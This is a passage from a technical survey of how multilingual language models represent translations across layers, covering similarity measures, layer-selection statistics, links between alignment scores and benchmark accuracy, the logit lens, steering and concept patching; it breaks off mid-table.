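If training on one language already produces a similar structure, adding a second might not change how a model represents the first. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (*Double Trouble*, 2026) tested this by comparing how different models represent English. They trained 40 decoders, each with 310 million parameters, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight other languages. They matched the models on either the amount of English or the total amount of training, and used either the same English documents or different ones.

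For each pair of models, they fitted a rotation on 3,000 common English words and then compared 1,000 other English concepts. Their main measure uses 50 contrasts, such as red against white. It compares how far along each contrast a concept such as "wedding dress" lies in the two models, and averages the differences. They corrected every result by subtracting the average difference between English-only models trained from different random starting points. Values above zero therefore exceed ordinary variation between training runs.

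| Measure of disagreement | Token embeddings | Deeper hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Position along the 50 contrasts | 0.014 | 0.386 |
| Cosine similarities between concepts | 0.014 | 0.042 |
| 25 nearest neighbours | 0.029 | 0.015 |

By the main measure, bilingual and English-only models have nearly the same token embeddings, but their deeper states differ clearly, most of all in the middle layers. This difference remained when both models were trained on the same amount of English. The nearest neighbours, however, differ less in the deeper states than in the token embeddings. The main measure also grows with the length of the vectors, which may explain part of the gap between the token embeddings (0.014) and the deeper states (0.386). The peak in the middle layers remained after Mukherjee and colleagues scaled all vectors to the same length.

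The fitted rotation matters less than the paper suggests. A rotation turns a concept and the direction from red to white together, so it can't change the concept's position along that direction. It can't change the other two measures either, which explains why all the results were identical whether the researchers fitted the rotation to token embeddings or to deeper states. The disagreement is therefore a difference in structure that no rotation could remove. A more flexible linear map didn't remove it either, and raised the main measure from 0.386 to 0.580.

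The experiment doesn't show whether the second language moved English concepts closer to their translations, because it never compared the two languages' vectors. Each bilingual combination had only one training run, so the differences between the eight languages are less certain than the overall result.

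## Choosing the layer and reading the layer curve

All of these tests give a separate result at each layer. A plot of the results against depth, called a layer curve, usually starts low, peaks in the middle or somewhat later, and falls near the output. Reporting only the highest point can make a chance result look real. The fall near the output is easy to mistake for a loss of shared meaning.

### Why similarity rises and falls

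*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* shows the usual pattern in Llama 3 8B, a 32-layer decoder. It projected the last token's hidden state onto two dimensions for 1,000 sentences in each of five languages. Each language had its own cluster in the first layers. The clusters converged towards the middle layers and separated again in the last ones. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, but Japanese and Korean never fully merged with it.

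Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, found a similar rise and fall in four encoders and five decoders with between 270 million and 10.7 billion parameters. They used a measure called average neuron-wise correlation (ANC). For each of the $d$ numbers in a vector, it correlates the values for English sentences, $\mathbf{x}_k$, with the values for their translations, $\mathbf{y}_k$:

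$$\mathrm{ANC}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\big|\mathrm{corr}(\mathbf{x}_k,\mathbf{y}_k)\big|$$

A high ANC requires the same positions in the vector to behave alike in both languages. Two spaces that match only after a rotation can get a high CKA but will usually get a low ANC.

Similarity starts low because early layers mostly reflect which tokens are in the text. Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, grouped 28 languages by the similarity of multilingual BERT's vectors for the same content. In the first five layers, the groups almost exactly matched groups based on counts of shared subwords. These layers often separated Kazakh, which was written in Cyrillic in the data, from its relatives Turkish, Azerbaijani and Uzbek, but from layer 6 onwards all four were grouped together.

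Specific neurons contribute to the later rise. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* looked in layers 1 to 20 of Llama 3 8B for neurons that move vectors towards the centre of the region that two languages share. Zeroing the top 1,000, about 0.2 percent of all neurons, sharply reduced the gap between translations and unrelated sentences. Zeroing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

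The fall near the output happens in decoders because their final vectors have to predict the next word in a particular language. "The opposite of hot is" should continue with "cold", and "Lo contrario de caliente es" with "frío", so their final vectors have to differ even if the model represented the idea of cold in the same way a few layers earlier. Encoders trained to fill in masked words also have to produce words in a particular language. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) suggests that this is why the last few layers of its bilingual encoders had the lowest similarity.

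A fall in the cosine between translations at late layers doesn't show that the model has lost the equivalence. In NLLB-200's encoder, for example, this cosine fell at the last layer while the separation between concepts slightly improved. Centring the vectors per language helps identify the cause. If retrieval stays high after centring, the fall came mostly from the language offset, but if retrieval falls too, the vectors have become harder to match.

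The similarity measure can also cause the fall. Del and Fishel trained three 12-layer encoders on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian that differed only in where they normalise their vectors. In one of them, CKA dropped to about zero at layer 6 and stayed there, yet a search among 10,000 French sentences at those layers still found the translations of more than half of the English ones. After training on an English reasoning task, this model was as accurate in French as the other two, at 72 percent. A second training run gave the same near-zero CKA, while ANC showed the usual rise and mild decline. Del and Fishel suspect the cause is the extra weight CKA gives to high-variance directions.

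### The dispute over multilingual BERT

Two studies of the same model found opposite trends in the similarity between languages across its early layers. Singh and colleagues represented each text by the hidden state of its opening marker and compared languages with PWCCA. Similarity fell with depth until a jump at the last layer, and they concluded that the model separates languages instead of building a shared space. Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, averaged the hidden states of the ordinary tokens and used CKA. Similarity between English and Russian rose to 78 percent at layer 5 and then declined. They noted the conflict with Singh and colleagues' results but did not resolve it.

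Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, tried each combination of pooling and measure on the same translations:

| Vector for each text | PWCCA | CKA or SVCCA (a related correlation measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | Similarity falls with depth | Similarity rises |
| Mean of the tokens | Similarity rises slightly | Similarity rises |

The decline appeared only with both of Singh and colleagues' choices, and changing either one removed it.

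The opening marker is a poor choice for representing a sentence because its input embedding is the same for every text, and it picks up information about the sentence only through attention. In the first five layers, the cosine between its vectors was close to 1 for both translations and random pairs, and a search among 10,000 sentences found almost no translations. Singh and colleagues had therefore measured the highest similarity in layers where the marker was almost useless for identifying a sentence. Even in later layers, mean pooling was about 30 percentage points more accurate.

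This explains why the marker was misleading, but not why PWCCA fell with depth while the other two measures rose on the same vectors. The measures may have differed because PWCCA can give weight to directions in which the vectors barely vary, while CKA is dominated by directions with high variance and Del and Fishel's version of SVCCA used only 20 components.

Muller and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on a similarity measure. They replaced the weights of two layers at a time with random ones, trained the model to parse English sentences, and tested it on other languages. Resetting layers 1 and 2 lowered the parsing score by 1.0 point in English and by an average of 15.8 points in the other languages. Resetting layers 11 and 12 lowered it by 0.1 points in English and slightly improved it in the other languages. The lower layers therefore matter most for transferring a skill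 between languages, and the pretrained weights of the last layers, where similarity falls, contribute little.

The curve doesn't always begin with a rise. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) also used mean pooling and CKA, but found the highest similarity in the first few layers of its bilingual encoders. The grouping by language family that Singh and colleagues found is also real, since Del and Fishel found similar groups with mean pooling and CKA, in layers where most languages were highly similar. So a model can place related languages closer together and still represent translations similarly.

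### Tracking bilingual features during training

A single similarity score doesn't show what two languages share at a given layer. In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) examined this with sparse autoencoders. These small networks learn to rebuild each hidden state from a few vectors, called features. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, and each token could use only 32. Inaba and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and training stage of five English-Japanese decoders with 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters.

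They called a feature English or Japanese if more than 90 percent of its strong activations came from that language, and mixed otherwise. They also measured whether the tokens that activate a feature have similar meanings:

$$R=1-\frac{H_{\text{meaning}}}{H_{\text{token}}}$$

Here $H_{\text{token}}$ is the entropy of the tokens, which is higher when a feature's activations are spread over more tokens. $H_{\text{meaning}}$ is the entropy after grouping tokens with similar meanings. Suppose "dog" accounts for 50 percent of a feature's activations, "cat" for 40 percent and "hat" for 10 percent. If "dog" and "cat" form one group, $R$ is 0.66.

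At layer 14 of the largest model, the features went through three stages during training. Before about 0.4 billion tokens, most features were mixed, meaning they responded to words in more than one language, but those words were unrelated. Between 0.4 and 4 billion tokens, features became more consistent in meaning and more specific to one language. For example, one responded to "give", "gave" and "given". After that, the share of mixed features rose again while their meanings stayed consistent. One feature in the fully trained model responded to "assign", "assigned" and the Japanese word for "assign".

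In the fully trained model, mixed features with a consistent meaning were most common in the middle layers. The lowest layers had many mixed features too, but these often combined unrelated words, such as English "on" and the Japanese word for Antarctica. Features in the upper layers were more often specific to one language and tended to respond to phrases of several tokens, such as Japanese addresses. In the smallest model, the late increase in mixed features was much weaker.

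Some of the apparent sharing may come from shared tokens. A feature that responds to only one token gets an $R$ of 1 by definition, so a feature for a digit that appears in both languages would count as mixed and perfectly consistent. The results also cover only one pair of languages, and the autoencoders reconstruct the hidden states imperfectly.

To test whether the mixed features are useful, Inaba and colleagues added information from the fully trained 3.7-billion-parameter model to a copy trained on only about 40 billion tokens. At layer 14, they rebuilt part of the trained model's hidden state from 5,000 features of one type and added a tenth of the result to the copy's hidden state. The table shows perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

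| Features added | English text | Japanese text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.70 | 25.78 |
| English | 18.53 | 25.64 |
| Japanese | 18.65 | 25.33 |
| Mixed | 18.36 | 25.20 |

Mixed features helped each language slightly more than that language's own features did. This suggests that they carry useful information, but that information may not be about translation, since a feature for numbers or punctuation could also help in both languages.

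### Where the output language takes over

Tamo and colleagues looked for the layers where large decoders switch to the language of their answer. They gave Bloom 7.1B and Qwen-3 32B the same exam questions in English and five other languages, and computed the cosine between the English version and each other version. In Bloom, the cosines were between 0.97 and 0.99 in the middle layers. Between layers 24 and 30, they fell as low as 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi. In Qwen, they stayed at about 0.99 for Spanish and French and just under 0.9 for Hindi from layer 6 to layer 55, then fell slightly.

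A second method, the logit lens, converts each layer's hidden states into words as if that layer were the last. In Qwen, these words were mostly English until layer 55, even for questions in other languages. Tamo and colleagues conclude that the early layers bring languages into a shared space, the middle layers solve the task in that space, and the last layers produce text in the chosen language.

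The cosines are weak evidence for the shared space because the study did not compare them with cosines between unrelated questions. The study also averaged over every token, including the first. That token has extreme values in the middle layers, which could produce the same plateau for any two prompts.

The study's training experiment is stronger evidence about the last layers. Tamo and colleagues trained only the last layer of Bloom and the last two layers of Qwen to answer in the language of the question. When the instructions were in English and the question was in another language, this training raised the share of Qwen's exam answers in the question's language from 8 percent to almost 100 percent, and raised accuracy from 61 to 74 percent. When they trained randomly chosen layers instead, accuracy fell below 2 percent.

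The last layers are therefore a good place to control the output language, but they may not be the only one, since Zheng and colleagues switched the language of a model's answers by adding a vector in its middle layers. Tamo and colleagues also take the unchanged similarity in the middle layers after training as evidence that the shared space survived. But they had frozen those layers, and later layers can't affect earlier ones on the same input, so the result was guaranteed.

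### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

Testing every layer and reporting the best one gives chance many opportunities to produce a high score. Suppose a model's vectors contain no information about translation, and a researcher checks for each of 100 words whether its translation is closer than one mismatched word. The expected score at each layer is 50 percent, and the probability of scoring at least 59 percent is 0.044. If the results at 32 layers were independent, the probability that at least one layer reaches 59 percent would be

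$$1-(1-0.044)^{32}\approx 0.76$$

If a model did not represent translation equivalence, its best layer would still score 60 percent on average. A test that treats this layer as the only one gives a score of 60 percent a p-value of 0.03, so the paper would report a significant result.

Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the output of the layer before it. If 32 layers behaved like 8 independent ones, the probability would still be 30 percent, and the best score would average about 57 percent.

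A safer procedure separates the choice of layer from the test:

1. Before looking at any results, split the items at random into two halves, keeping different forms of the same word together.
2. On the first half, compute the chosen score at every layer and pick the best layer.
3. Report that layer's score on the second half. Then swap the halves and average the two scores.
4. Plot the whole curve as well, with confidence intervals, alongside the curves for shuffled pairs and an untrained copy of the model.

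In the example, the score on the second half would average 50 percent, as it should. But a score on 50 words is less precise, with a standard deviation of about 7 points, compared with 5 points on 100 words. If the best layer differs greatly between the two halves, the curve is probably too flat or noisy to support a claim about where it peaks.

When there are too few items to split, a permutation test can correct for the choice of layer. Each round shuffles the translations, using the same shuffle for all layers to preserve the dependence between them, and records the highest score at any layer. The researcher then compares the real best score with these shuffled best scores.

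Each bootstrap round should use the same resampled words at every layer, so that the researcher can compute a confidence interval for the difference between two layers. This is a better test than checking whether the layers' separate intervals overlap, because the same easy and hard words affect both layers.

The curve should show retrieval accuracy or the gap relative to its spread. Raw cosines are not comparable across layers because anisotropy changes with depth. Some software normalises the last layer's vectors before returning them, which can cause a sudden jump or drop at the end of the curve.

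Models with different numbers of layers are easier to compare by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total. Layer 8 is two thirds of the way through multilingual BERT but a quarter of the way through Llama 3 8B. In Tamo and colleagues' results, the late change begins around layer 24 of 30 in Bloom and layer 55 of 64 in Qwen, which are relative depths of about 80 and 86 percent.

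## Whether a high score predicts better performance

Researchers often use similarity scores to estimate how well a model will work in languages that have no benchmarks. This works fairly well within one model, because the model is usually more accurate on multiple-choice tests in languages with higher scores. The scores are poor predictors of which of two models is better, and training that raises a score may barely change performance.

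### Comparing languages within one model

To test whether a score predicts performance, researchers compute it for each language in a model and correlate it with the model's accuracy on a benchmark in the same languages. Kargaran and colleagues did this with nine decoders, eight with 7 to 9 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. They averaged MEXA, their two-way retrieval score, over all layers. The benchmarks were Belebele, a reading test in 116 languages besides English, and machine translations of two sets of English exam questions, MMLU and ARC, in just over 30 languages each. The table shows the correlations, averaged over the nine models.

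| Sentences used for MEXA | Belebele | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Bible | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Belebele takes its passages from FLORES, so a bad translation could lower both the MEXA score and the accuracy, but this overlap can't explain the equally high correlations with MMLU and ARC. Raw cosines predicted accuracy less well than MEXA. In Gemma 1, the average cosine between translations correlated with Belebele accuracy at 0.77, compared with 0.93 for MEXA.

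The correlations mostly reflect the difference between languages the model covers well and those it covers badly. In Llama 3.1 8B, French, German, Russian and Chinese all have a perfect MEXA score at their best layer, so the score can't predict differences in performance among them. Kargaran and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark with only about ten languages, most of them with plenty of available text, would not have supported their claims.

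The amount of training text could produce much of the correlation by itself. A model that has read more Spanish than Swahili will probably have better Spanish vectors and also answer Spanish questions better, even if the vectors contribute nothing to the answers. *ALEE* (2026) found that the quality of text-embedding models in a language correlated with the amount of text in that language in a common training corpus (0.77 on one dataset and 0.73 on another). *M-GATE* (2026) found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality in 29 languages and the logarithm of each language's share of a large web crawl.

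Suppose that a similarity score $x$ and accuracy $y$ correlate with the amount of text $z$ at 0.77 and 0.86. If the relations are linear and nothing else links the score to accuracy, the two will still correlate at 0.77 × 0.86, or 0.66. The partial correlation removes this part:

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

An observed correlation of 0.90 would then fall to 0.73. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different models and tests, and Kargaran and colleagues don't report a correlation that controls for training text.

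Even a partial correlation of 0.73 could be too high, because web share is a rough measure of how much of a language is in a model's training data. Turkish, Arabic and Hindi are common on the web, yet none appears in the list of languages that make up at least 0.005 percent of Llama 2's training data. *M-GATE* notes that Maltese, an official EU language, has more carefully prepared parallel text than its web presence suggests. Such errors in measuring training data make the correction for it too weak. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) adds that languages with little text may also differ in tokenization, range of genres and data quality, so controlling for the amount alone is not enough.

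Similarity rose with the amount of training text even between the separately trained models in Zhou and colleagues' study, so the first half of the explanation does not require transfer.

Similarity between two languages' vectors seems to predict performance better than linguistic similarity does. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) gave models worked examples in one language and questions in another. Vector similarity predicted success much better, although the strength of the link varied by task and model. Muller and colleagues had also found that vector similarity and performance were linked in multilingual BERT, with correlations of 0.76 for parsing and 0.75 for tagging parts of speech, but only 0.47 for recognising names.

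A useful check is to fit two predictors of accuracy, one using only the amount of text and one that also uses the similarity score, and compare them on languages left out of the fitting. Closely related languages should be left out together, because otherwise the model's accuracy in Norwegian could make its accuracy in Danish easy to predict regardless of the similarity score.

### Comparing models

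MEXA measures how well a model's representations of a language match its representations of English, so how well it predicts performance depends on how good the model is in English. The table uses the averages that Kargaran and colleagues report for Belebele, with MEXA taken at each language's best layer. Random guessing on Belebele would score 25 percent.

| Model | English accuracy (%) | Average MEXA | Accuracy in other languages (%) | Estimate (%) |
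|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 41.6 | 0.36 | 27.6 | 30.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 0.25 | 30.3 | 30.7 |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | 77.1 | 0.20 | 36.3 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 | 0.65 | 57.1 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.8 | 0.72 | 70.9 | 73.0 |

MEXA scores rank the first three models in the reverse order of their accuracy in languages other than English. Llama 1 has the highest score but the lowest accuracy, probably because it has little English ability to transfer.

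Kargaran and colleagues therefore multiply MEXA by English accuracy, and suggest ¼ + ¾ × (MEXA × English accuracy) as an ideal line for estimating accuracy. This can't be quite right. For a language that matches English perfectly in Llama 2, it predicts 61 percent, well above the model's 48 percent in English. The last column of the table instead scales only the part of English accuracy above chance:

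$$\text{estimate}=\tfrac14+\text{MEXA}\times\left(\text{English accuracy}-\tfrac14\right)$$

This correctly ranks OLMo above the two older Llama models, but it is still usually too high across the nine models, by as much as 10 percentage points for Llama 3.

The larger models tested in Lim, Aji and Cohn's (2025) *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* were more accurate, even though they departed further from the shared, English-like space. The study gave multiple-choice questions in up to 122 languages to three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. At regular intervals through the layers, it used the logit lens to compare the probability of the answers in the question's language with that of the same answers in English. The middle layers of the two smaller Gemma models favoured English, but in the 27-billion-parameter version, the question's own language overtook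 English from layer 22 onwards.

Within a single model, languages that departed further from English usually had worse results, but on Belebele this relationship was weaker in larger models. The correlation between a language's departure from English and the share of correct answers it had in common with other languages was −0.5 in Qwen 2.5 3B, −0.1 in the 7B model and 0.0 in the 32B model. Lim and colleagues suggest that larger models have room to store and retrieve knowledge separately in each language. On another benchmark, which covered only ten languages, the correlation with accuracy was about −0.9 at all three sizes.

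Unlike MEXA, their measure records which language's words a hidden state lies closest to. A large offset between languages can change which words are closest without making translations harder to match. Llama 3.1's average MEXA score was 0.77 at 70 billion parameters and 0.65 at 8 billion, so a larger model may separate its languages more and still match translations better.

### The tokenizer experiment

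von Rad and colleagues compared models under much tighter control. Each of their bilingual models learned English and one of German, French, Arabic or Chinese, in equal amounts. All the tokenizers had about 64,000 tokens, but they divided them among 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages. With fewer languages to cover, a tokenizer can give each one more whole words and useful word parts.

To measure transfer, they compared each bilingual model with a model trained on the target language alone, after both had read the same number of tokens in that language:

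$$\text{transfer}=\frac{L_{\text{alone}}-L_{\text{bilingual}}}{L_{\text{alone}}}$$

$L$ is the average number of bits a model needs to predict each byte of new text, so lower is better. Counting per byte makes the results comparable across tokenizers that split the same text into different numbers of tokens. If the single-language model needs 1.00 bits and the bilingual one 0.98, transfer is 2 percent. A negative value means adding the second language made predictions worse.

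| Languages covered by the tokenizer | First English-German layer with MEXA of at least 0.90 | Transfer into the partner language (%) | Transfer into English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | 13 | −0.19 | −2.76 |
| 20 | 12 | −0.69 | −3.08 |
| 5 | 11 | −0.68 | −2.43 |
| 2 | 10 | −0.65 | −2.29 |

The transfer columns average all four language pairs. Translations became easy to match three layers earlier, but transfer did not differ detectably between tokenizers, either into the partner language (F(3,9) = 1.05, p = 0.42) or into English (F(3,9) = 3.33, p = 0.07). The language pair mattered more. Adding English helped French, made little difference to German, and harmed Arabic and Chinese.

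This is compatible with the high correlations Kargaran and colleagues found. They compared different languages in the same model, while this experiment tracks the same language as its match with English improves. The fairer, five-language tokenizer raised benchmark accuracy by an average of 5.2 points in German and 2.3 in English. MEXA and accuracy can therefore rise together across models even when the second language contributes no more than before, since a better tokenizer can improve both directly.

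The null result is imprecise because the experiment covers only four language pairs, with one training run for each combination. Each transfer column has 16 values, which leave only 9 degrees of freedom for estimating the noise after allowing for the average effect of each tokenizer and each pair. The resulting 95 percent interval for the advantage of the two-language tokenizer over the 419-language one is about −1.2 to 0.3 percentage points for transfer into the partner language and about −0.15 to 1.1 for transfer into English. A large benefit to the partner languages is therefore unlikely, but an improvement of one point into English remains possible, and that would be substantial next to an average transfer of −2.6.

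The result also may not apply to languages with little text. All four partner languages have plenty, and the models had been trained on about 11 billion tokens of the target language when they were compared. Transfer generally shrank during training before levelling off at 8 to 10 billion tokens, so a language with only 100 million tokens could gain far more from a better match with English.

The models did share more factual knowledge across languages with the better tokenizers, except in Chinese. In the English-Arabic model with the 419-language tokenizer, disabling one language's neurons for a fact did 10 percent as much damage in the other language as disabling that other language's own neurons, after subtracting the effect of neurons for unrelated facts. With the two-language tokenizer, it did 33 percent as much. The English-French figures were 34 and 56 percent.

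### Training a model to match translations

If better matching causes better performance, raising it deliberately should help. Liu and Niehues first found that retrieval accuracy in the middle layers correlated with performance across languages, at 0.56 in Llama 3 8B and 0.70 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The task was slot filling, which means marking details such as the time in a request to set an alarm. They then trained both models on tasks in a few languages, and in alternate steps trained the middle layer to match translations. For a sentence vector $\mathbf{u}_i$ with translation $\mathbf{v}_i$, the second kind of step reduces

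$$-\log\frac{e^{s(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{v}_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{v}_j)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the cosine, the sum covers the sentences in the same training batch, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest wrong candidates count. The loss is small when the translation is much closer than the others.

The slot-filling experiments used parallel sentences between English and five languages, including Welsh, Javanese and Swahili. A few hundred sentences were enough for the languages with the least text. The table shows the change compared with task training alone, in languages that had no task examples. F1 combines the share of details the model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and COMET is an automatic score for translation quality. Both run from 0 to 100 here.

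| Model and task | Change in retrieval accuracy (points) | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, slot filling | +33.8 | +1.5 F1 |
| Qwen 2.5, slot filling | −0.4 | +1.8 F1 |
| Llama 3, translation from English | +29.2 | +1.1 COMET |
| Qwen 2.5, translation from English | +36.8 | 0.0 COMET |

The method usually helped, but the size of the change in retrieval barely predicted the size of the benefit. Qwen's slot filling improved while its retrieval score stayed the same. In the translation task, its retrieval score improved but its translation did not. The retrieval gains for translation may be overstated, because the test sentences overlapped with the training data.

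Most of the slot-filling gain was in the five languages with parallel sentences, where F1 rose by 3.8 in Llama and 4.9 in Qwen. Exposure to text in these languages doesn't explain the gain by itself. When Liu and Niehues applied the same loss to layer 8 of Llama instead of layer 16, average F1 in the languages without task examples fell from 60.2 to 58.0. At layer 32, the last, it rose to 62.0, slightly above the 61.7 for layer 16, although this improved retrieval almost only in the final layer. On a harder task with longer texts, the method raised F1 by 1.0 in the two aligned languages but lowered it by 1.0 in the languages that had task examples.

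Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found an even weaker connection between similarity scores and performance in the encoder XLM-R. They trained versions of it on parallel text in four language pairs, using seven combinations of objectives, then trained them to classify English sentences and tested them in nine other languages. When they froze the encoder and trained only a classifier on top, every combination that included matching whole sentences raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points, from 72 percent. When they trained the whole model, accuracy was already 88 percent without the parallel text, and the same combinations changed it by at most one point. Matching only tokens lowered accuracy in both set-ups. The similarity scores did not reliably predict which versions would improve.

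Their explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which training changes the model's weights. A small step of size $\eta$ that improves matching changes the loss on the task by about

$$-\eta\,\mathbf{g}_{\text{task}}\cdot\mathbf{g}_{\text{match}}$$

Veitsman and colleagues found that the gradients for matching translations and for the task were often nearly at right angles, so their dot product was close to zero. In those cases, learning to match translations barely helps or harms the task at first.

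*Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) found that this kind of training works best for small encoders and distant languages. For one small version of multilingual BERT trained on English examples, it raised accuracy in tagging Arabic parts of speech by 15.8 points.

### Understanding a word and producing it

Kargaran and colleagues used only multiple-choice benchmarks, so the model never has to write in the language. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna and colleagues tested whether models can produce words in a language by asking Llama 3.1 8B and the multilingual decoder Aya-23 8B to translate words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. They used the logit lens to check whether any of the layers shortly before the last gave a correct word for the concept in any language other than the source. If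 one did but the final answer was wrong, they counted a translation failure.

Llama's final answers were correct only 35 percent of the time on average, and translation failures made up 59 percent of its errors. These failures accounted for more than half of the errors in 78 percent of the 108 language pairs for Llama and 65 percent for Aya-23. From Spanish into Marathi, they made up 91 percent of Llama's errors. With Telugu input, Aya-23 reached the right concept for only about a quarter of the words, so most of those errors came before the translation stage.

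The method probably overstates translation failure, because it accepts a correct intermediate answer at any of several layers and in any of dozens of languages, but checks the final answer only once, in the target language. The result also covers only single words. But the difference between languages is hard to dismiss, because final accuracy varied greatly with the target language while intermediate accuracy varied little. In a small check on four language pairs, Llama 3.1 70B produced about as many correct intermediate answers as the 8B model and translated more of them correctly.

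A high MEXA score can therefore predict that a model will understand questions in Marathi without predicting that it will write good Marathi. *mOthello* (2024) reports a result consistent with this, from an experiment with artificial languages for the moves of the board game Othello. A shared internal space was not enough for a skill to transfer between these languages, but transfer appeared when training also gave them a common output space.

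### Comparing single items

Comparing items within one language controls for differences between languages in the total amount of training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) did this for facts that rarely occur in the training data. In 11 of 12 languages, facts that the model recalled correctly had vectors closer to those of their English versions than facts it got wrong did. There was little difference in Ukrainian. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, found a similar tendency in reading and reasoning questions, but only 8 of their 33 comparisons were statistically significant.

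These results suggest that, in a given language, a model is somewhat more likely to answer a question correctly when it represents the question similarly to its English version. Question difficulty could still explain this link, since short questions with common words are easier both to match to their English versions and to answer. Ravisankar and colleagues reduced this problem by using only questions that the model answered correctly in English. A stricter test would also compare questions with the same length, number of tokens and word frequency in the target language.

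## Testing whether the model uses the shared representation

A model may answer a question correctly more often when its vectors for the Italian and English versions match, even if it doesn't use the match to reach the answer. The tokenizer experiment of von Rad and colleagues suggests that the match could be a by-product, since matching improved but transfer did not. Researchers test whether a model uses the shared representation by changing its hidden states and observing the output. These experiments grew out of a simpler method, the logit lens.

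### Reading a middle layer with the logit lens

A decoder turns its final hidden state into next-token probabilities with an output matrix $U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to the state $\mathbf{h}^{(j)}$ at an earlier layer $j$:

$$P_j(t)=\frac{e^{\,U_t\cdot\mathbf{h}^{(j)}}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\,U_{t'}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{(j)}}}$$

This needs no training, because the hidden states have the same number of dimensions at every layer.

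*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) applied the lens to three Llama 2 models, whose training text was about 90 percent English. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives French "fleur" (flower) and leaves the Chinese word blank. In the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers, the lens gave almost equal probability to every token. From layer 41 to 70, it favoured the correct word in English, such as "flower". The Chinese word became more probable than the English one only in the last ten layers.

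Wendler and colleagues prefer the interpretation that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts that happen to lie closer to English words, over the more obvious one that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese. For example, suppose the first number in a vector represents the concept of a flower, the second represents the language, and the third holds other information about the context. Let the output row for "flower" be (3, 1, 0) and the row for the Chinese word be (2, −1, 0). A hidden state of (1, 0, 10) contains no information about language, but it scores 3 for the English word and 2 for the Chinese one, so the lens makes the English word 2.7 times as likely. English rows could have larger concept values because so much of the training data was in English.

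The third number is by far the largest in this state, but it has no effect on the lens's output. The real model's states also seem to contain plenty of content that the lens doesn't pick up. Wendler and colleagues measured how strongly these states point towards the output rows, on a scale where an average row scores 100 percent. The states scored about 20 percent until layer 70 and then rose to 30 percent.

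Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found the same pattern in ordinary text. They gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages and compared the probability of the next Chinese token with that of its English translation. The English token was more likely from layer 17 until layer 31, near the end of the model. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, Chinese tokens were more likely in the middle layers even when the text was English.

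BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, had no dominant language in its middle layers. The tokens nearest to its hidden states there were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. But translations had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences did, so unreadable lens output is not evidence against a shared representation.

### Steering one language with words from another

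The lens doesn't change the model's computation, so it can't show whether later layers use the information it finds. Wu and colleagues therefore also changed the model's states. They took the difference between Llama 3's middle-layer states for "Good" and "Bad" and added a multiple of it to the states at the beginning of a Spanish or Chinese text. The model's continuations became more positive or more negative, depending on whether the difference pointed toward "Good" or "Bad". In Spanish, the English words worked about as well as "Bueno" and "Malo". The continuations stayed about as fluent and relevant as they were without the change.

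In another test, researchers gave the model sums such as "4=1+", which it normally completes with 3. When they added the difference between the internal states that lead to the English words "two" and "three", the model wrote 2 instead, then "+1", so the equation still held. With the difference added at the best strength, this worked for more than 90 percent of the sums. The change from 3 to 2 is the important result because it shows that a difference taken from English words can alter an answer in digits. The "+1" is weaker evidence, because the 2 was already in the model's input by then.

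Steering by sentiment changes a very broad property. A model could share a direction for "good" across languages and still represent "dog" and "perro" separately, so testing whether it represents particular translations as equivalent requires a more specific change.

### Concept patching

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with a state from another run. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues developed a version for translation equivalents in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. Körner and colleagues illustrate it with the concepts "mill" and "skirt":

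1. Write prompts that translate "mill" between other languages, such as Spanish "molino" into English and Polish "młyn" into Russian. Each prompt begins with five worked examples for other words.
2. Record the hidden state at the last token of "molino" and of "młyn", at a chosen layer and every later one. Average the states across the prompts, separately for each layer.
3. Give the model a prompt that translates Estonian "seelik" (skirt) into French. At the last token of "seelik", replace the hidden states with the averages for "mill".
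4. Let the model write its answer.

Without the replacement, the right answer is "jupe", French for skirt. With it, the possible answers mean different things:

| Answer | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| "moulin" (French for mill) | The inserted states supplied the concept, and the prompt supplied the language |
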